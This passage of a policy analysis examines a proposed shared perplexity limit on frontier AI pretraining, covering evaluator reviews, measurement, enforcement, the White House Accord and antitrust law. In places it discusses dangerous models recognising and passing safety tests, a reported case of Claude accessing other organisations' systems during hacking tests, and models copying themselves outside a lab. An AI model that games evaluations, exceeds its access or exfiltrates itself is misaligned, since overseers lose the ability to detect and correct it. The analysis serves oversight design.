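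Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July 2026. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

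The argument that a model is safe because its abilities are limited gets weaker as the model improves, and passing a shared limit means training a more capable model. Labs would then need to rely on alignment or monitoring instead, the parts of the safety argument that METR found least convincing.

A reviewer can accept a conclusion while rejecting the case for it, as METR did in an earlier review. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report, which argued that models up to Claude Opus 4.6 carried very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR criticized the staff survey used as part of the evidence for its small sample, framing and coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of what people had learned about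 Opus 4.6 since its release, including METR's own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

Filling a gap in the safety case this way would not be acceptable at a shared limit. The missing evidence arrived only because people had been using the model, and Pachocki wants critics to have attacked the safety case by the time of first use. A reviewer would therefore have to judge whether the argument was good enough at the time of review, even if everyone suspected that its conclusion was true.

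Reviewers and labs can also disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already passed the company's early warning threshold for this risk. Anthropic had also updated its threshold for automated AI research since its previous risk report. It may have had good reasons, but an industry milestone would no longer be shared if each lab could revise it for itself.

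### What labs would have to publish

Critics can attack a safety case only if they can see the evidence. The loss curves from OpenAI and Anthropic provide some of it, and Mowshowitz argues on Don't Worry About the Vase that every frontier lab should publish its scores. In September, OpenAI also disclosed that its research organization got 3.1 days of work from AI agents for every day its people worked. According to The Next Web, the company thinks such disclosures should eventually be mandatory.

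draganover proposes something more specific. Every lab would publish how its base models' perplexity relates to the length of task its finished models can do silently, as OpenAI has already done. This would be a particularly good standard to adopt alongside a common limit, because it would show how much the existing monitors are likely to lose when the score falls by another hundredth.

Some evidence would be useful to competitors as well as critics. Anthropic said its redactions from METR's October assessment were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That concern is reasonable in a scheme meant to slow development, but a lab could also cite it to hide embarrassing results. METR addressed this by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A transparency standard could require such a table in every assessment,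 so that readers at least knew when a reviewer's conclusion depended on secret evidence.

Outside review can also improve a lab's own searches. In July, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three incidents in which Claude had gained access to other organizations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company discovered in August, while preparing material for METR, that the search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found nothing else as serious. A safety case written in July would have given the wrong number of incidents, even though nobody had meant to hide anything.

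### Whether any evidence could be strong enough

An objection from Zach Stein-Perlman applies to every milestone. In his comment on Manheim's post, he writes that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe, even if it is, and that researchers are unlikely to find a way soon.

Passing a test is convincing evidence of safety only if dangerous models would usually fail it. Suppose people initially put the chance that the next model is dangerous at 10%, and a safe model would pass the test 90% of the time. If a dangerous model would pass 60% of the time, perhaps because it recognizes tests, a pass lowers the estimated chance of danger only to about 7%. If a dangerous model would pass just 5% of the time, the estimate falls to 0.6%. The test's value therefore depends on how often a dangerous model would pass, which researchers can measure only with models they have made dangerous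 on purpose. METR's doubt that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk concerns this same rate.

The design arguably still works if Stein-Perlman is right, because the limit stays in place without evidence. But the longer a limit holds, the more money labs lose by respecting it, and the stronger the temptation to accept a weak monitor as the promised successor. If nobody can honestly meet a milestone, labs may eventually claim to have met it anyway, or the agreement may collapse.

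A better reply is that Pachocki proposes a series of limits, so the evidence at each one has to justify only a short step to the next, not all further progress. If labs test checkpoints on the way and can go back to an earlier model, they can be somewhat less certain than they would need to be before an unlimited run. Several imperfect methods can also provide fairly strong evidence together if they fail for different reasons. In the example above, if a dangerous model would pass each of two independent tests 20% of the time, passing both would lower the estimated chance that the model is dangerous from 10% to about half a percent.

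Stein-Perlman's preferred measures have the same problem. A compute cap would give researchers more time to notice trouble, but someone would still have to use the same tests to decide whether lifting it was safe.

The reply holds only if the steps are short and the mistakes are reversible. If a model copied itself outside the lab, or helped someone steal its weights, the lab could not recall it by returning to an earlier checkpoint. Stein-Perlman's objection still stands for dangers of that kind, because a lab would need strong evidence before taking even a small step.

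## Who would set, measure and check the limits

In his November essay, Pachocki doesn't say who would choose the limit, measure the scores, decide whether a lab's evidence is good enough for it to take the next step, or act if a lab went beyond the limit. The labs, an industry body, independent evaluators and a government could each do some of this work, but none is well suited to all of it.

### Choosing the limit

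The labs could agree on a number fastest, because only they know the scores of their unreleased models, but each would also know which number suited it. Suppose three labs have base models at 0.73, 0.76 and 0.80 on a shared test. The lab at 0.80 would gain from a limit of 0.73, which would stop the leading lab at once and let the other two catch up. The leading lab would prefer 0.68. A compromise would probably depend more on the labs' bargaining power than on how dangerous the models were.

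An industry body could reduce this conflict by collecting the scores in confidence and proposing a figure. One candidate is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. But such a body depends on its members for funding, and a member that disliked the figure could threaten to leave.

Independent evaluators have no product to protect. They could tell the negotiators what existing models can do at each score, but they can't predict what models will be able to do at 0.70 any better than the labs can. They also have no mandate to decide how much risk the public should bear. A government has the strongest claim to make that decision, but the labs would probably reach the limit before it did so, and it might favor a number that kept its own country's companies ahead. It seems more realistic for the labs to set a provisional first limit, which a government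 could later tighten, than to wait for a law.

### Measuring the score

At present each lab measures its own models. OpenAI and Anthropic both chose their own test text, ran the test and drew the chart. This is quick and cheap, and it gives the public a baseline, because a lab that has published a score of 0.73 can't easily claim 0.75 for the same model later. But this approach leaves out most of what a checker would need.

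| What a checker needs | Why | What self-reported scores on private code supply |
|---|---|---|
| The base model, or supervised access to it | To confirm that the score belongs to the model the lab is using | Nothing; outsiders see only the result |
| Test text the lab has not seen | To rule out memorized or hand-picked text | OpenAI keeps its test code out of training, but OpenAI wrote the code and chose the sample |
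| Training records | To find choices that made the score look worse | Nothing |
| Evidence that no undeclared model exists | To confirm that the lab has not passed the limit in secret | Nothing; both labs included unreleased models, but each decided which to show |

An evaluator could check a model without taking it away from the lab. They could bring new text, run the model on the lab's computers and leave with the probability the model gave to each token. The text would then have been on the lab's machines, so the evaluator would need to erase it under supervision or use different text next time.

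Evaluators would also have to control the program that runs the test, which they could do by writing it themselves. If the program moved 3% of the probability at every position to tokens that never occur, each surprise would rise by −ln 0.97, or about 0.03. A model at 0.69 would then score 0.72 and seem to be within a limit of 0.70, even though its weights hadn't changed.

Other distortions happen during training. According to 机器之心, Kaplan mentions changing how the learning rate (how much the weights are adjusted at each step) falls at the end of a run, and adding a second training goal alongside prediction. A lab could also let the formats of its training data and the test text diverge. Auditors could look for such choices in the training code, as Larsen and colleagues suggest. Kaplan also lists text diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage instead of writing one token after another.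 Diffusion models usually give only an upper bound on their loss, so a limit would need a separate rule for them.

Proving that a lab has no undeclared model is the hardest task. A checker could compare the work a lab's chips did with the training runs it declared. If each chip manages 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the run of 6 × 10^25 operations in the earlier example would occupy about 19,000 chips for 90 days. That is 2% of the computing power of a company with a million such chips. Dean and Larsen hope to reduce the error in compute accounting only to about 6%, so a checker who relied on the accounts alone could miss the run.

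Staff are a useful second source of evidence. A secret model is of little use unless researchers work with it, and any of them could report it. A large secret program would be much riskier to run if evaluators could talk to staff and laws protected employees who speak up. A small team with a single hidden checkpoint would still be hard to find.

### Evaluators inside the labs

Kaplan would put the checkers inside the companies, with access similar to an employee's. Faisal reports that they would test the strongest internal models and verify the lab's own measurements on models that outsiders can't access.

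Apollo Research, which tests whether models secretly work against their developers, explains the need for such access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model shortly before its release. The danger behind the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development, so a test of the final version could not have caught it. Early access matters even more for a perplexity limit, because a lab would cross it during pretraining, possibly months before it had a model to release.

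Both leading labs have begun to give independent evaluators access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started to receive employee-like access. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. It says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess, and that some evidence, such as compute and training information, has to stay private because it is commercially sensitive. Seven weeks later Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve, so labs can evidently change their view of what is too sensitive to share.

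OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo Research and METR, on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but says the agreements fall short of Altman's 12 September pledge of employee-level access.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources or if companies ignore their findings when making decisions. It proposes that evaluators try to verify or refute specific safety claims by the developer. A perplexity limit suits this method well because it gives evaluators a clear claim to test, such as "No base model at this company scores below 0.70", which one counterexample would refute.

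The evaluator METR may already have Anthropic's perplexity scores. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy at the advocacy group Encode, saying he strongly suspects that METR's unredacted assessment of Anthropic included them, though he had no inside information. If he is right, independent measurement at Anthropic would need new permissions more than new access.

For now, embedded evaluators are best placed to measure the score. An industry body could keep the shared test text and publish the results, if its staff did not report to any one lab. A government institute such as AISI could also do the work and protect secrets by law, but a foreign lab might refuse to let it in.

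### Judging the milestone

A lab waiting at the limit wants the research milestone declared met, while a rival further back may want a longer delay so that it can catch up. Labs judging one another would therefore be biased. A vote in an industry body would have the same problem, because members that had not reached the limit could outvote the two or three that had.

Independent evaluators are better placed, and METR's reviews of Anthropic show that they will criticize a company's evidence in public. But there are few of them. METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, which helps keep the standard the same at both companies, but a mistake in its methods could let both continue when neither should. If each lab hires its own evaluator, it can also look for a lenient one. The labs could instead pay into a common fund and let someone else assign the evaluators.

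Competitors would also have to trust a verdict based partly on evidence they may not see. At a minimum, they could ask for a list of the withheld evidence, like the one METR published with its October assessment of Anthropic. Without such a list, the labs still waiting would suspect favoritism.

A government could require a lab to show officials everything and could make the final permission legally binding. But officials might approve a weak monitor because they feared losing ground to another country, or refuse a good one for political reasons. Requiring two approvals would guard against some of these mistakes. Evaluators would publish a finding that the milestone had been met, and only then could a public authority lift the limit.

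### Responding to a breach

If one lab passes the limit, the simplest response for the others is to resume training too. That removes the offender's advantage but also ends the restraint the agreement was meant to provide. The other labs could instead withhold safety research or security warnings from the offender, although this might make its model more dangerous.

An industry body has more power over its members when outsiders back it. American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Its inspectors grade every plant, insurers take the grades into account, and a federal regulator can close a plant. AI labs have no comparable body with a regulator behind it. Evaluators could publicly report a breach, which would embarrass the lab and might drive away staff and customers, but they could not make the lab delete the model.

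Only a government can impose a large fine or prohibit use of the model. The fine needed to deter cheating depends on the chance of discovery, so better measurement can reduce the fine required. Suppose a lab would earn an extra $2 billion by secretly continuing for a few months. If checkers would catch it 20% of the time, the fine would have to be above $10 billion to make cheating unprofitable on average. If they would catch it 80% of the time, a fine above $2.5 billion would be enough.

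The response should also distinguish accidents from deception. If a lab that accidentally overshot the limit by 0.005 faced the same penalty as one that hid a model for six months, it would have less reason to report its mistake.

### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document that President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September, is the closest thing to an existing forum for these decisions. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which SpaceX now owns.

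The companies accepted four layers of control. They will monitor the capabilities and alignment of models during training and use, and an internal team will check that this monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator will also check the monitoring. A committee of independent board members will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

These layers cover part of what a common limit needs. The external auditor could measure a score, and the board committee could order a training run to stop. But under the Accord, auditors check whether a company's controls work, and a company could have excellent controls while training a model at 0.65. The company's own board also decides how to respond to a failure. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."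 Trump told reporters that the Accord was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Altman had this promise in mind when he suggested that discussing perplexity could further the Accord's goals. He did not say that the other signatories had agreed to discuss it.

A first common rule on perplexity would fit naturally in such standards, even if it only required every company to report its scores to its auditor. The signatories would have to agree on that rule soon if they wanted a limit at 0.70, because OpenAI could reach that level within months at METR's faster rate.

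Congress could supply the authority that the Accord lacks. Mascellino reports that the signatories left open turning their measures into laws or regulations later, but the Accord creates no new legal requirements. Amodei's outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* combines a speed limit with embedded evaluators and requirements for risk assessment, testing and auditing. Such a law could give evaluators a legal right to enter labs and give a regulator the power to act on their findings. It would have to apply during training, because requiring approval only before release would come too late to enforce a limit on pretraining.

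### Why a lab would join, cheat or wait

Whether a lab keeps to a voluntary limit depends on what it expects its rivals to do and how much it fears the technology. The numbers in this invented example represent how much a lab values each outcome.

| | Rival stops at the limit | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| This lab stops | 3 | 0 |
| This lab continues | 2 | 1 |

This lab would rather both labs stopped than continue alone, because it believes that even its own model might be dangerous. Its worst outcome is to stop while the rival continues. If it thinks the rival is more likely than not to stop, stopping is the better choice. Inspections could be enough to sustain such an agreement, since they give each lab reason to trust the other.

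If the lab values racing ahead alone at 4 instead of 2, it does better by continuing, whatever its rival does. Inspections can't change that unless they can lead to a penalty. OpenAI and Anthropic both talk like a lab that values racing ahead alone at 2. Their recent pauses and delays are some evidence that they mean it, but each company chose how long to wait and could restart when it liked.

Joining can also bring commercial benefits. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top" in which job candidates choose the company with the more responsible practice and tell the others why. He says that after a few candidates do this, rival companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This isn't neutral evidence, because he is describing his own firm's recruiting, and a company gives up less by copying a popular practice than by halting a training run. He also concedes that the effect is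 stronger when the leading company sets the example, which gives labs an argument for staying in front.

A lab well short of the limit gives up almost nothing by signing. If the limit is 0.70 and its best model scores 0.80, the lab gains a reputation for responsibility now and can decide later whether to comply. A signature is therefore most informative when it comes from a lab close to the limit.

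Labs also have an incentive to delay signing, because a lab that waits can study its competitors' scores without revealing its own and see where the limit is likely to fall. If every lab does this, none will sign. One solution is an agreement that takes effect only after certain named companies have joined, so that no early signatory has to stop alone.

### Competition law

Amodei warned in September that some coordination between labs would need government support. It would need this support because competition authorities are suspicious of agreements between rivals to hold back a product. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn agreements to cut output almost automatically, but they usually weigh the benefits and harms of industry safety standards. A shared limit resembles both, because it is a safety standard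 that works by stopping companies from making better products.

The labs' most natural defense is that competition is pushing them to build dangerous systems. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The engineers' society had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe structures. The Court held that competitors can't justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

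The President's approval would not give the companies immunity from antitrust law either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and encouraged their scheme to support prices. The Supreme Court replied that only Congress could have given them immunity. The Justice Department might decline to sue over a limit agreed under the Accord, but state attorneys general and private companies could still sue, and private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses.

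In the EU, an agreement between competitors to limit technology can be a cartel even if it doesn't fix prices. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by revealing the cartel. A perplexity limit might be treated differently, because it is meant to protect the public, whereas the carmakers' agreement made the air dirtier, and EU law can exempt agreements whose benefits outweigh the harm to competition.

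The legal risk varies widely across the proposal. Agreeing on how to calculate bits per byte is fairly safe. Publishing old scores is safer than telling rivals about future training runs, so any forecasts should go to an evaluator who keeps them confidential. The riskiest part is the promise not to train beyond the limit. Each lab could avoid an agreement with its rivals by adopting its own limit independently, which is close to how Kaplan describes the plan, but a lab that made its promise depend on its rivals' promises would be entering into one.

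Labs may lobby together for a law that imposes a limit, since American courts protect joint petitions to the government. They could also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which it says whether it intends to challenge a planned agreement. That would reduce the uncertainty, but other plaintiffs could still sue, and only a statute would fully protect the labs in the United States.

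### How earlier voluntary thresholds held

Labs have made a similar promise before. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Each company agreed to define thresholds at which a model's risks became intolerable and to publish its safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each also agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

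The commitments led most of the leading companies to publish policies, although xAI had only a draft by the deadline. The policies had some effect. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter security and misuse protections because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold that required them. The threshold did not bar Anthropic from selling the model.

The promises to hold back have proved less durable. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets its thresholds. The new version allows the company to loosen its requirements if even one other developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

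Anthropic changed its policy twice in ways that bear on Pachocki's plan. Shortly before it applied the stricter protections to Opus 4, it narrowed the security standard to exclude some threats from sophisticated insiders. In February 2026, in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it dropped its commitment to pause training unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind. The company argued that stopping alone would do little good if less careful developers kept going.

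This record supports Pachocki's call for *common* limits, because both companies loosened their policies partly out of concern about what others would do. A shared number is also harder to reinterpret than "intolerable" risk. But the companies set their own Seoul thresholds and could change them, and a common limit would have the same weakness if signatories could amend it at will. Requiring a fixed notice period, public reasons and an evaluator's opinion before any change would make it harder for them to loosen the limit quietly.

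### Labs that have not joined

No lab has yet adopted a numerical limit. By 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only signatories of the Accord known to have published loss curves for successive frontier models. Kaplan said he was "eager to collaborate on shared measures for pacing", but he rejected loss as the sole basis for a limit. Google, Meta and SpaceX had not published comparable curves or, as far as is known, answered Pachocki publicly. Mowshowitz has called on Google to release its scores, and Ajeya Cotra of METR hopes that other companies will follow OpenAI.

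Google's absence matters most if its models are near the limit, because OpenAI and Anthropic could not tell whether Google was level with them or ahead when they stopped. SpaceX and Meta may be further from the limit, but each could catch up while the others paused. Companies outside the Accord, such as Microsoft, which trains its own models, would also have to join eventually.

Chinese developers pose a harder problem, because American laws and auditors can't reach most of them. The limit might still work for a while without them. If members stopped at 0.70 while the best outside lab was at 0.78 on the same test and improving by 0.10 a year, that lab would reach the limit in just under ten months. If members had not met the milestone by then, they would have to either let the lab pass them or break their promise.

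An agreement could address this with a clause that suspends the limit if an outsider passes it. Members would then risk less by joining, but they would also have a reason to exaggerate what outsiders had achieved. The clause should therefore require a measurement by an independent evaluator, which members could hardly obtain for a secret Chinese model. They would have to judge the model by the capabilities of its finished products, which show much less about the base model.

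Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls on advanced chips. He credits the White House with taking steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The two countries could use a hotline to warn each other, but not to inspect each other's training runs. Zhipu's signature in Seoul suggests that some Chinese companies will make broad safety promises. Allowing foreign evaluators to examine an unreleased model would be a much bigger concession, and American labs might refuse it too.

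Open-weight models are easier to measure, since anyone can download a published base model and calculate its score. But if a member released a base model at 0.71, a company outside the agreement could pretrain it a little further and bring it below 0.70, at a fraction of the cost of starting from scratch. The original developer would have kept its promise, and nobody could recall the weights. A common limit would therefore need a stricter figure for open-weight models, such as 0.75, and the companies that rely on releasing them would have good reason to oppose it.
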